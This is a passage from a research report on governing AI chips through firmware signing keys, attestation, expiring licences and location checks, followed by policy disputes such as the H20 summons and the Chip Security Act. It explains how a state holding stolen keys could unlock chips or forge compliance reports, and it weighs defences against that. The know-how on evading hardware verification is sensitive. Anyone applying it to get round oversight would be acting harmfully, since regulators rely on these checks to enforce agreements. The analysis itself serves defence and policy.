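or about 1 in 200. But if the state used a stolen firmware key, all 100,000 chips are physically intact. The inspectors could examine every one without finding any damage, and would need a way to check the firmware that doesn't rely on the firmware's own reports.

The designs differ in which stolen keys would unlock a chip. With licences in firmware, a thief would need either the vendor's key or the regulator's. With the main off-switch design, a thief would need the regulator's key, but nobody could replace that key afterwards. The guard processor needs several keys for an update, though a single licence key would still be a weak point if one authority issued all the licences. Petrie and colleagues propose that a group of states could control licences too. Ansari rates a related idea, joint approval of training runs, as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype and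 it's not clear how the parties would manage the keys.

### A state with 100,000 chips

Suppose a state has legally bought 100,000 identical AI chips. A foreign regulator issues their licences, and remote servers check their locations. The chips all accept the same firmware key and licence key, but each has its own device key. The state wants to use the chips without limits and gets hold of one of these keys.

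| Key lost | Chips affected | Would a remote verifier notice? | Would revocation restore control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | All 100,000 if firmware checks the licences, none if off-switch circuits do | Only if something outside the firmware measures it | No, because the state can refuse the update |
| Certificate key | None directly, but the state can forge reports about all 100,000 | Yes, if it has its own list of device keys | Yes for reports, because verifiers can reject the key |
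| Licence key | All 100,000 | Only if the chips report their use | No, because the chips go on accepting the old key |
| One location server's key | None if the servers only report, possibly all if chips check their own location | Probably, if other servers disagree | Yes if the servers only report, otherwise the chips need an update |
| One device key | 1 | Perhaps, if the chip and a copy both answer | Yes, by blocking that key |

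If the state stopped cooperating but stole nothing, the weekly licences would run out and the chips would stop within about a week. The regulator wouldn't have to reach the chips or know where they were. With a stolen licence key, however, the state could keep the chips running without contacting the regulator.

The regulator could create a new licence key, and the vendor could put the matching public key in new firmware, but the state would have no reason to install it. The regulator might normally force an update by issuing licences only for the new version, but the state can now write its own licences. An update wouldn't help with off-switch circuits. Revocation would still be useful for owners elsewhere who want to keep following the rules, and the vendor could put a new key in its next chips.

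The state might prefer to keep the theft secret. If it had stolen only the licence key, the chips would still be running genuine firmware, and an attestation report that included the amount of computing would show more computing than the regulator had allowed. Petrie suggests requiring reports of licence use for another reason, to stop owners from saving up licences. The state could refuse to send such reports, but refusing would warn the regulator.

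The state could hide more if it had the firmware key. If fixed code in the chip measures the firmware before it starts, and signs the result with a device key that the firmware cannot use, a verifier will see an unfamiliar measurement when the firmware has been altered. But if the firmware measures itself or can use the device key, an altered version can report the genuine version's measurements. The state could also keep applying for licences it no longer needed, so that the regulator saw nothing unusual. Revoking the key would not affect these chips. The H100 supports key revocation, but this mainly helps owners who want to keep firmware signed with a stolen key off their chips.

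The certificate key doesn't unlock anything directly, but it could become almost as useful as a key that does if the regulator issues licences only to chips with good reports. A state with the certificate key could create a new device key, certify it as belonging to one of its chips and use it to sign reports that the chip was following the rules. The regulator would then send a genuine licence, which the real chip could use for forbidden work unless its firmware prevented this. A verifier with a reliable list of the original device keys would reject the new key. The vendor could later recertify the genuine device keys without changing the chips, because the verifiers check the certificates.

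The key of a single location server is less useful to a state, because the regulator can investigate if that server reports that a chip is nearby while others measure long delays to it. The risk is greater if each chip checks its own location and accepts a result from any single server. The state could then use the key to set up a false server beside the chips, and all of them might accept it.

A single device key covers only one of the state's 100,000 chips, so the state would have to extract 100,000 keys to impersonate them all this way. This would be much easier if the factory generated the keys outside the chips and kept a file of them, because one theft could then yield every key, as with SIM cards.

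### Spying compared with unlocking

In most of the historical cases, the agencies wanted to secretly read someone else's communications. A state that wants to unlock its own chips needs something different, so some cases are more relevant than others.

Whether a state needs to cheat in secret depends on whether the chips verify a treaty or enforce it. Petrie and Aarne expect a state to cheat covertly if the chips verify the treaty, because a state willing to break it openly wouldn't need to fool the verifier. They think such an operation might involve hundreds of people. If the chips enforce the treaty, the state may instead break it openly and have thousands of experts look for a flaw it can exploit on all its chips. Petrie's off-switch paper also considers a state that openly tries to unlock its chips, but only as its "ambitious" threat model.

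When the Americans found the bugs in their typewriters, the Soviets lost their source. A state that has unlocked its own chips, by contrast, can keep using them after the unlocking is discovered. The vendor could still refuse to sell it more chips or spare parts, and other states could retaliate. Discovery would therefore matter less to a state that expected to lose access to foreign chips anyway.

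Unlocking also has to work on a large scale. A single NSA implant in Syria's internet backbone exposed the call records of a whole mobile network, but a single unlocked AI chip is of little use for training a large model. The state needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 accelerators and recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days. If 100,000 such chips worked equally efficiently, they could do the same amount of computing as that 54-day period in about nine days:

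16,000 × 54 ÷ 100,000 = 8.64

Even a temporary loss of control could be serious. A verifier that took three months to notice the loss might discover it only after the state had finished training a model. Restoring the limits would stop further training on those chips, but the state would still have the model.

Interdiction is pointless against the chips themselves, because the state already has them, but it could be very useful against the equipment that checks them. A regulator might buy only a few dozen location servers, and fewer hardware security modules to hold its keys, which is few enough for an agency to alter by hand. Any seals, cameras or measuring devices that inspectors bring into the country will pass through customs, as the American typewriters did on their way to the embassy in Moscow.

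Vendor subversion also threatens governed AI chips, but with different targets. A regulator would depend on the maker of its security modules much as Crypto AG's customers depended on that company. If the modules' random-number generator were predictable to an agency, as Dual_EC was to anyone who held its secret number, the agency might be able to work out the licence key without breaking into the regulator's building. Petrie and Aarne point out that states under a treaty may also help to design the chips that will monitor them. In their example, a state influences the design of the enclosure to make it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack.

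The SIM card and SecurID thefts matter mainly for designs that use shared secrets, or for factories that keep copies of device keys. An agency that copied SIM keys could use them to decrypt calls it had recorded years earlier, but an old licence key is useful only to a state that still has chips that accept it.

The thefts and misuse of signing keys apply to AI chips most directly in how the attackers got access to the keys. However Storm-0558 obtained Microsoft's key, the same method might also work against a regulator, and the method used at SolarWinds might work against a vendor's firmware. But Stuxnet's makers could choose from the keys of many companies, whereas an AI chip accepts firmware from very few signers.

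The way victims recovered from those thefts applies much less well to AI chips. Microsoft could reject the stolen key on its own servers, and the customers of SolarWinds and F5 wanted to get rid of the intruders. The owner of an unlocked AI chip wants to keep it unlocked. The closest precedent is the PlayStation 3, whose owners used Sony's exposed keys to run software that Sony had not approved. The case is good evidence of how hard it is to recover from the exposure of a fixed key when owners don't cooperate. It is not good evidence of how often states would try to steal such a key, because the PlayStation owners were hobbyists.

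No state is publicly known to have stolen a key to unlock AI chips it owned. But few AI chips have had limits that a state would want to remove, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence about what states would do if such limits became common.

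## Defences for signing keys and roots of trust

Some defences make a key harder to steal, while others limit what a thief can do with it or help people notice the theft. Most are in ordinary use somewhere, but few exist in AI accelerators.

### Offline keys and key ceremonies

A vendor that signs firmware only a few times a year can keep the key in a hardware security module with no network connection, locked in a safe. When the vendor needs a signature, several authorised people meet for a key ceremony, in which they unlock the module together and follow a written script in front of witnesses.

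The best-known ceremony protects the root key of the Domain Name System, which turns internet names into addresses. About four times a year, ICANN, the organisation that manages the key, holds a ceremony at one of two American sites and streams it online. At least three of the site's seven key officers, who are volunteers from outside ICANN, must take part. The participants use the root key only to sign the working keys for the next three months, then return it to a safe.

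If a vendor signs only in an offline ceremony, an intruder on its network finds neither the key nor a machine that can sign with it. A ceremony would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack, because the file was altered before signing and the participants would have signed it even if they had followed the procedure correctly.

They also have to trust the maker of the module. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for such modules. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but researchers broke an older IBM model, and it is unclear how well the current ones would resist an attack by a state.

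Key ceremonies are slow. In February 2020 ICANN postponed one for several days because a safe wouldn't open. A vendor with an urgent security fix may not be able to wait that long, and a regulator that signs ten licences a minute can't hold a ceremony for each one.

### Splitting a key between several holders

In threshold signing, a signature needs the cooperation of at least *k* out of *n* key holders, so a thief can't copy the whole key from one place. The idea builds on a method for sharing secrets that Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7. Its owner hides it in a formula:

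*f*(*x*) = 7 + 2*x* + 3*x*²

The owner then gives five people the values for *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 23, 40, 63 and 92. Any three of these values are enough to work out the formula. The first three people, for example, can recover the secret like this:

3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7

Two people can't do it, because every possible secret has a formula of this kind that fits their two values. (Real systems use a special arithmetic that makes this strictly true.)

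Simple secret sharing leaves the secret vulnerable when someone puts it together on one machine to use it. Threshold signing avoids this by having each holder use their share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into one ordinary signature without anyone assembling the key. Because the result is an ordinary signature, a vendor could introduce threshold signing for chips it has already sold. However, the whole key for those chips has already existed, so the vendor would have to be sure that no old copy survives.

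Petrie and Aarne's proposed guard processor instead counts separate signatures from the approved parties. This method shows who approved an update, but it needs new logic in the chip.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much splitting a key can help. Suppose there are five holders, any three can sign, and an attacker has a 0.2 chance of compromising each one. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least three holders fall is

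10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

This is less than a third of the 0.2 risk with a single holder. But the holders may all use the same model of security module, or receive the same altered file from the same build server. If there is a 0.1 chance of a flaw that defeats all of them at once, the risk becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058 ≈ 0.15

With the same common flaw, a single holder would have a risk of 0.28, so splitting the key still helps. Raising the threshold helps much less, because the risk can't fall below 0.1.

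A high threshold also makes it easier to block an urgent update. If three of five holders must sign, any three can block the update by refusing. The last column of the table assumes that each holder independently has a 0.1 chance of refusing or being unreachable.

| Signatures needed (of 5) | Risk of theft, independent holders | Risk of theft with a common flaw | Refusals that block an update | Chance that an urgent update fails |
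|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 71% | 5 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 26% | 34% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 15% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 11% | 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 1 | 41% |

With these figures, requiring five signatures instead of three would reduce the risk of theft from 15 to 10 per cent, but 40 per cent of urgent updates would fail. It would make more sense to remove the shared flaw, for instance by buying the holders' modules from different makers. Thiergart and colleagues apply this principle to network encryption by requiring two encryptors from different suppliers, one behind the other.

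Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes. A new version of the whole system might need a large majority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a fixed range. States that distrust each other may have further reasons to refuse.

### Keys made inside the device

If each chip generates its own device key, the factory has no file of keys for an agency to copy, but the vendor still has to guard its certificate key and its firmware signing key.

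Petrie and Aarne describe a way to avoid storing the device key. A physically unclonable function measures tiny manufacturing differences in the hardware and recalculates the same key from them whenever the chip needs it. It could measure the sealed enclosure around the chip, for example through a conductive mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting through the mesh would change the measurements, so the chip could no longer recreate its key. This needs no battery, so it could also protect chips during shipping.

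The method has two weaknesses. Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors. The accelerator can also keep computing after the key is lost, unless the key decrypts something it needs, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could use it on every chip, and that one employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

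### Revocation when the owner refuses

Replacing a root key is difficult even when everyone involved wants the change to work. ICANN planned to replace the Domain Name System's root key in October 2017, but postponed the change by a year because some network operators' systems didn't seem to have picked up the new key.

The owner of an unlocked AI chip doesn't want a stolen key to be revoked, and he can block the revocation order because he controls the network connection. Even if the order gets through, it may have no effect, because chips often record such changes by burning a fuse, which takes a higher voltage than normal operation. Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable the supply of that voltage if it is outside the protected circuit.

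*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more optimistic about revocation, which it treats as a common function of cryptographic systems that keeps a stolen key from causing permanent damage. This is right for keys that a verifier checks on its own servers, as Microsoft did with the key Storm-0558 stole, but too hopeful for keys that chips check in an uncooperative owner's data centre.

According to Petrie and Aarne, voluntary updates are enough if the chips only report on their use, but not if they have to enforce new rules. They are enough for reporting because each report shows which version of the rules the chip is following.

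### Licences that expire

Petrie argues that no "off" signal can reliably reach a chip in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet. Expiring licences avoid this problem because the chip stops working unless it keeps receiving permission, so an owner who blocks all messages shuts down his own chips.

The licences can travel by any channel, so the chips don't need an internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, to bring licences into an isolated data centre without letting secrets out. This works if the regulator can write a licence without receiving data from the chip. In Petrie's off-switch design, the chip first has to send out fresh random numbers, about 10 kilobytes, and he concedes that this may worry the operators of isolated data centres.

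Expiring licences add a new key to guard, and that key has to be in constant use. The system can also fail without an attack. If licences last one day, a two-day outage at the regulator stops every chip. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

A regulator could limit the damage from a theft by using two keys, much as ICANN does. It would keep a root licence key offline and use it every three months to approve a new working key, which would sign the weekly licences. Each approval would state the highest serial number that the working key may put on a licence. If the chips also refused any licence for more than a week of computing, a thief with the working key could keep each chip running for at most about 13 weeks, but a thief with the root key could still run the chips indefinitely.

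Petrie and Aarne consider a fallback for customers who fear that a regulator might cut them off. The chip could always run at a reduced speed under a fixed set of basic rules, whatever the regulator did. This would also reduce the harm if someone destroyed the licence key. But nobody could force an owner to fix a security flaw in the fallback.

### Public logs and reproducible builds

A public log can reveal firmware that a thief has signed on his own computer with a stolen key. The vendor publishes a fingerprint of every release in the log, and anyone can read it and detect whether an entry has been removed or changed. Chips or verifiers then reject firmware that isn't in the log, even if its signature is valid.

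Web browsers already use public logs to check certificates. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google. Google engineers responded by designing public logs for certificates, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required proof that new certificates are in them. Apple keeps a public log of software for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run some of its AI features. An iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in that log.

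If a governed AI chip ran only firmware whose fingerprint appeared in a public log, someone with a stolen firmware key would have to publish the fingerprint of their altered version or steal the log's key as well. With both keys, they could show an isolated chip a false log that nobody else sees. The chip could require signatures from several independent witnesses who have all seen the same log, but it would then need to store their public keys too. The log would also let the vendor detect altered firmware, but this is of little use against an owner who doesn't mind being caught, because the firmware can still run once its fingerprint is listed.

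A fingerprint doesn't show what the firmware does, either. To find out, outsiders need the source code and a reproducible build, a process that produces the same file every time. Two builds of the same code normally differ in small ways, for example because each contains its build time. If developers remove these differences, anyone with the source code and the right tools can build the program and compare fingerprints. Volunteers have made most packages reproducible in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

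SolarWinds lacked this defence. A second build on a separate machine would have differed from the one that Sunspot had altered. If a different team made the second build, the people at a key ceremony could also compare its fingerprint with that of the file in front of them.

Reproducible builds don't help if the weakness is in the source code. The intruder's constant at Juniper was in the source code, so every rebuild would have contained it. The build tools can also be corrupt. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, can secretly add a back door to whatever it builds, including later versions of itself.

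The main drawback for AI chips is probably the loss of secrecy, because accelerator firmware is generally proprietary. A vendor that won't publish its source code could still let a few outside reviewers build the firmware under a confidentiality agreement.

### Caliptra and open designs

An open design lets outsiders read the circuits and firmware of the root of trust and look for deliberate weaknesses. The main example for data centres is Caliptra, a small security block that chip makers can build into their processors. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022 (Bryankel, *Caliptra 2.1*, Microsoft blog post, 2025). Anyone can contribute, but the four founders decide major technical questions by a three-quarters vote (CHIPS Alliance, *Caliptra*, 2025).

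The Caliptra 2.0 specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) allows firmware to carry two signatures, one from the chip's maker and one from its owner. Someone who steals only the maker's key then can't install altered firmware on a customer's chips. This protects an honest owner well, but it would not stop an owner who steals the maker's key to unlock his own chips, because he already has the second key. A governed chip would need a regulator as the second signer.

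The second feature concerns the chip's identity. MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *Mjolnir*, explain that the chip derives its attestation keys from a secret that is unique to it and from measurements of the firmware it starts. In simplified form:

key = *h*(device secret, firmware measurement)

Altered firmware produces a different key, even if it has a valid signature from the vendor, so it can't sign reports under the genuine version's identity. A remote verifier can therefore tell the two apart. The identity is also renewable, so a new owner doesn't have to rely on the previous owner's certificates. But attestation alone does not stop the chip from running.

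The specification leaves defence against two of the routes in the historical cases to others. It excludes attacks that open the chip, and it excludes security at the factory that installs the device secrets, although it calls factory security "critical". A chip maker could therefore follow the open design exactly and still lose its device secrets, much as the SIM card industry lost its keys. The programme that CHIPS Alliance published for an industry summit in October 2026 includes sessions on secure key distribution and certificate refresh, so engineers are still working on these problems.

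An open design can still have flaws. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that looks for security bugs in open roots of trust. When they tested it on Caliptra and two similar projects, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT, the maintainers confirmed 64 previously unknown security bugs, 37 of them in Caliptra's runtime firmware. In an earlier bug of the kind the agents look for, Caliptra accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was allowed to give them.

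The count includes missing precautions that an attacker could exploit only with some other ability, such as physical access, and the researchers did not attack any chips in use. But the count is still large for projects that experts had already reviewed. Bryankel says that outside firms formally verify each Caliptra release and that independent reviewers examine it. More bugs probably remain, because when the researchers ran one version of their system five times on the same code, 16 of the 25 issues it found appeared in only one run.

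An intelligence agency can search the same public code with similar tools. The vendor can repair a firmware flaw once someone reports it, but a flaw in the circuits or the permanent start-up code will remain in every chip already made. Bryankel argues that a common design lets companies concentrate on securing one root of trust. This is probably true, but one permanent flaw could then affect several companies' products.

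Cost is not a serious obstacle. Caliptra 2.1 has about 1.64 million logic gates, or 6.6 million transistors at four per gate, which is less than 0.01 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. MacDonald and colleagues report that Caliptra is already in production but do not name an AI accelerator that contains it. According to the specification, AMD has committed to using Caliptra in its server chips, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in the chips they design for their own clouds.

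### Inspecting chips chosen at random

A published design is useful only if the finished chip matches it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an open root of trust could be a decoy, present on the chip but not connected to anything that matters. To rule this out, inspectors can take chips apart layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the published layout. They also have to check that the layout implements the design.

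This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose someone has altered 1 per cent of a large batch, and inspectors always recognise an altered chip. If they pick 300 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result is almost the same for a batch of 100,000 chips as for a million. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the sample costs $9 million excluding laboratory work, or 0.3 per cent of the price of 100,000 chips. If inspectors recognise an altered chip only half the time, the chance of finding one falls to about 78 per cent.

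Sampling works well against a back door added at the factory to many or all of the chips, but it does little when only a few targeted chips are altered. An agency that intercepts a shipment for one data centre may need to alter no more than 10 chips. If those 10 are among 100,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3 per cent chance of including one.

Inspecting a sample at the factory can't reveal tampering during shipping, so a buyer should choose its sample after delivery. If the buyer is the attacker, inspection before delivery can't help, because the buyer will alter the chips afterwards. A stolen signing key leaves no physical trace for inspectors to find.

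Inspection is also slow, since a modern chip may have up to 100 layers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests taking many copies of the chip and examining a different layer of each at the same time. This could quickly reveal a back door that is in every chip, but it would be much less likely to catch one that is in only some of them, because inspectors would see only one layer of each chip. If someone had changed a single layer in 1 per cent of the chips, examining 300 chips this way would again give only about a 3 per cent chance of detection. Inspectors could instead save time by scanning only the security block, but they would miss changes elsewhere.

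Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware. These methods needn't destroy the chip, so a buyer could use them on every unit, but they are less likely to reveal a small change in the circuits.

### What AI chips have in 2026

NVIDIA's accelerators already have secure boot, attestation and some form of key revocation. Updates that need signatures from several parties, expiring licences and off-switch circuits exist only as proposals for AI chips. Reuel and colleagues list anti-tamper hardware and enforcing limits on computing as open problems.

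Current accelerators don't meet all the requirements of the draft standard for SL5, a security level that Thiergart and colleagues aim to make possible by 2028 or 2029. They warn AI companies to approach chip vendors early, because a vendor can't add hardware security features to a chip after sending the design to the factory.

A vendor can introduce key ceremonies, threshold signing and independent builds much sooner than the whole stock of chips can be replaced, because these measures change how the company signs its firmware without changing the chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in guard processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to replace the others in advanced AI development.

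## When the vendor's own government is the suspect

Key ceremonies and hardware security modules protect a vendor's signing key from outsiders. They do little for a foreign buyer who fears the vendor's own government, which may be able to order the vendor to sign. In 2025 China publicly raised such a fear about an NVIDIA chip, partly because of American plans to make chips report their location.

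### China and the H20

The H20 is an AI accelerator that NVIDIA designed for sale in China within American export limits. The US government blocked sales in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

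Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) contains a translation of the notice in which the regulator gave two reasons for the summons. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It didn't name the experts or offer any technical evidence that the H20 could be located or shut down remotely.

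Under Chinese law, a summons can lead to a formal security review, though it is not itself a penalty. The American memory chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some operators of critical infrastructure in China had to remove its products. Ten days before the H20 summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain back doors, and suggested Chinese-made chips for sensitive posts. In August the authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

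The regulator may have been sincere, but China also wanted to promote its own chip makers and was in trade talks with the United States. The summons is therefore very weak evidence that the H20 had a back door, and better evidence that even a proposal for location checks can give a buying country a reason, or a pretext, to refuse chips. Chinese companies apparently still wanted American chips. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

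### NVIDIA's denial

NVIDIA replied that its chips have no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them." In its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company also argued that nobody should add them. It said that good security uses several layers so that no single failure compromises the system, and that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers would try to exploit. It compared such a switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. It did not object to optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

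This is a good argument against any switch that one key can operate. But NVIDIA's firmware signing key is already close to being a single point of failure. Even if the denial is true of the chips as sold, a government could later order the company to sign different firmware. Buyers can refuse updates, but refusing them all leaves known security flaws unpatched. Crypto AG's chief executive denied accusations that were true, and customers have no easy way to tell a denial like that from an honest one.

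### Trackers in the shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China (The Nation Thailand, *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, 2025). Two people with direct knowledge said the authorities did this only with selected shipments under investigation. Five others in the server trade knew of the practice. One 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers.

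Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative, and Super Micro declined to comment. NVIDIA said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products." That can be true even if a server with NVIDIA chips contains a tracker, because someone else may have put it there. Reuters' sources in the server trade did not know who installed the trackers or where along the route.

American investigators have used location trackers for decades on goods such as aircraft parts. A tracker shows only where a shipment is and does not read data or change what a chip does. But anyone who can hide a tracker inside a server on its way to a customer could also hide an implant there, so a foreign buyer has some reason to worry about both.

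The trackers are also easy to remove. One source had seen images and videos of resellers taking them out of servers. A chip's device key is harder to remove, which is why some lawmakers want the chip itself to help show where it is.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days. Exporters would have had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, about credible signs of diversion or tampering. The government would also have studied further mechanisms, including ways to slow or disable smuggled chips.

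On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version of the Chip Security Act, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026) quotes the bill's main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. As far as is practicable, the mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits at the buyer's site also count. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, argues that a smuggler could prepare for "periodic" audits and that inspectors should come at random.

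The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) likewise lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. The committee's version therefore doesn't necessarily require new functions in the chip. Reporting to the government may be optional too. Under a June 2026 draft amendment from the House Rules Committee (2026), the Commerce Department "may" require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the Bureau would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

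Supporters and critics disagree about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an American advocacy group's defence of the bill, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors, kill switches and spyware. The clause it quotes is weaker. It only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." (Geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The quoted words don't mention back doors or spyware. The Commerce Department probably couldn't use such a law to order a kill switch, but a company could still add one voluntarily, and Congress could require one in a later law.

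The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence act, and congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed little, but the leaders had not yet published the final text. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, so the bill will probably become law.

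Support had grown in November because of a scandal at NVIDIA. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a large NVIDIA customer in Singapore, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to NVIDIA's chief executive. Beijing called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). These reports concern chip sales, not signing keys, but they gave American lawmakers their own reason to ask who might influence the vendor.

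### The case for location checks

The Action Fund argues that without location checks, the US government must either block sales to whole regions or put up with smuggling. It cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024. If exporters could show that their chips had stayed in place, the government could safely allow more sales to friendly countries.

The group thinks a software update would be enough to let servers locate a chip to within about 50 miles by timing its replies, without reading the owner's data or slowing the chip. The exporting companies would keep the results and contact the government only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Isolated data centres could be audited instead.

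Fifty miles is optimistic, because ruling out anything further away requires a reply within about half a millisecond, so the server would have to be very close to the chip. Catching smugglers takes much less precision. A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur rules out mainland China. A coarse check also reveals less about the buyer. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an estimate that 100 to 500 new servers would be needed near the world's data centres, at about $25,000 a year each. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is small next to the value of the chips.

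### The case against

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, doubts that the checks would work. In July 2025, it and other groups asked Congress for a full review of whether the checks are feasible, and warned that the checks could cost too much and still fail. In March 2026, it called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

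This objection has become weaker. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when journalists asked it to confirm his account. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). NVIDIA says the software already covers more than 100,000 accelerators. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company has not explained exactly how audits will verify location. A tool that works for cooperative customers may also fail against a smuggler who tries to deceive it.

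The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that location checks could put the United States and its allies at risk even if the checks worked perfectly, because these countries would use the same chips in military and other sensitive systems. An enemy who found a flaw in the location mechanism might use it to locate those chips or disable them. Older chips could keep the flaw for years. The Center adds that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since a server in Singapore could belong to Google or to a Chinese shell company.

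The Center also warns that foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers, and the H20 dispute gives this some support. But the Center was writing about the original bill, and several of its objections concern a kill switch, which that bill only required the government to study.

### The Clipper chip

NVIDIA and the Center both cite the Clipper chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the government listen. Each chip had a permanent secret key. The government kept a copy in two halves, one at the standards institute NIST and the other at the Treasury Department. Keeping copies of keys for this purpose is called key escrow.

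For each call, the two phones agreed on a session key. The chip encrypted the session key with its permanent key and sent the result along with the call, in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field:

80 bits (encrypted session key) + 32 bits (serial number) + 16 bits (checksum) = 128 bits

Investigators with legal authority could use the serial number to request both halves of the permanent key, then recover the session key and decrypt the call. The receiving chip worked only if the checksum was correct, so that callers couldn't leave the field out.

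In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the checksum was too short. It had only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 40 minutes on average with the hardware he tested. The user then had strong encryption and a field that was useless to the police. The flaw let users shut the government out but did not let outsiders listen in, so the Center is wrong to say that it "allowed unauthorized access" through the back door. According to the Center, only one commercial phone ever contained the chip, and political support for the chip collapsed.

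Blaze's discovery is thus more of a warning to regulators than to buyers. Users had found a way to keep the encryption and escape the control, much as the owner of an AI chip might fake its location. Buyers have more to learn from the escrowed keys, because anyone who obtained both halves for a chip could decrypt its calls, including old recordings. A location check creates nothing comparable:

| System | What the central party holds | What a government that controls that party could do |
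|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | A copy of each chip's permanent key | Decrypt the owner's calls, past and future |
| Location reports | Records of roughly where each chip is | Find out where the chips are |
| Expiring licences | The key that signs licences | Stop the chips by refusing to renew |
| Firmware updates | The vendor's signing key | Change what the firmware does, if the owner installs the update |

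The Action Fund is therefore right that reporting a location is much less dangerous than escrowing decryption keys. But its argument that the vendor can add the check with a software update will not reassure a foreign buyer, because the vendor could add other functions the same way. NVIDIA had that power before anyone proposed the Act, though a legal duty to report locations would still give the buyer more code and connections to examine.

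Other data from the chips may reveal more than their location. Fleet Intelligence sends measurements from the customer's servers to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. Customers can inspect the public source code of the program that collects these measurements, but they can't control what an American court might demand from the service. The Action Fund itself points out that records of power use could reveal when a company trains its models.

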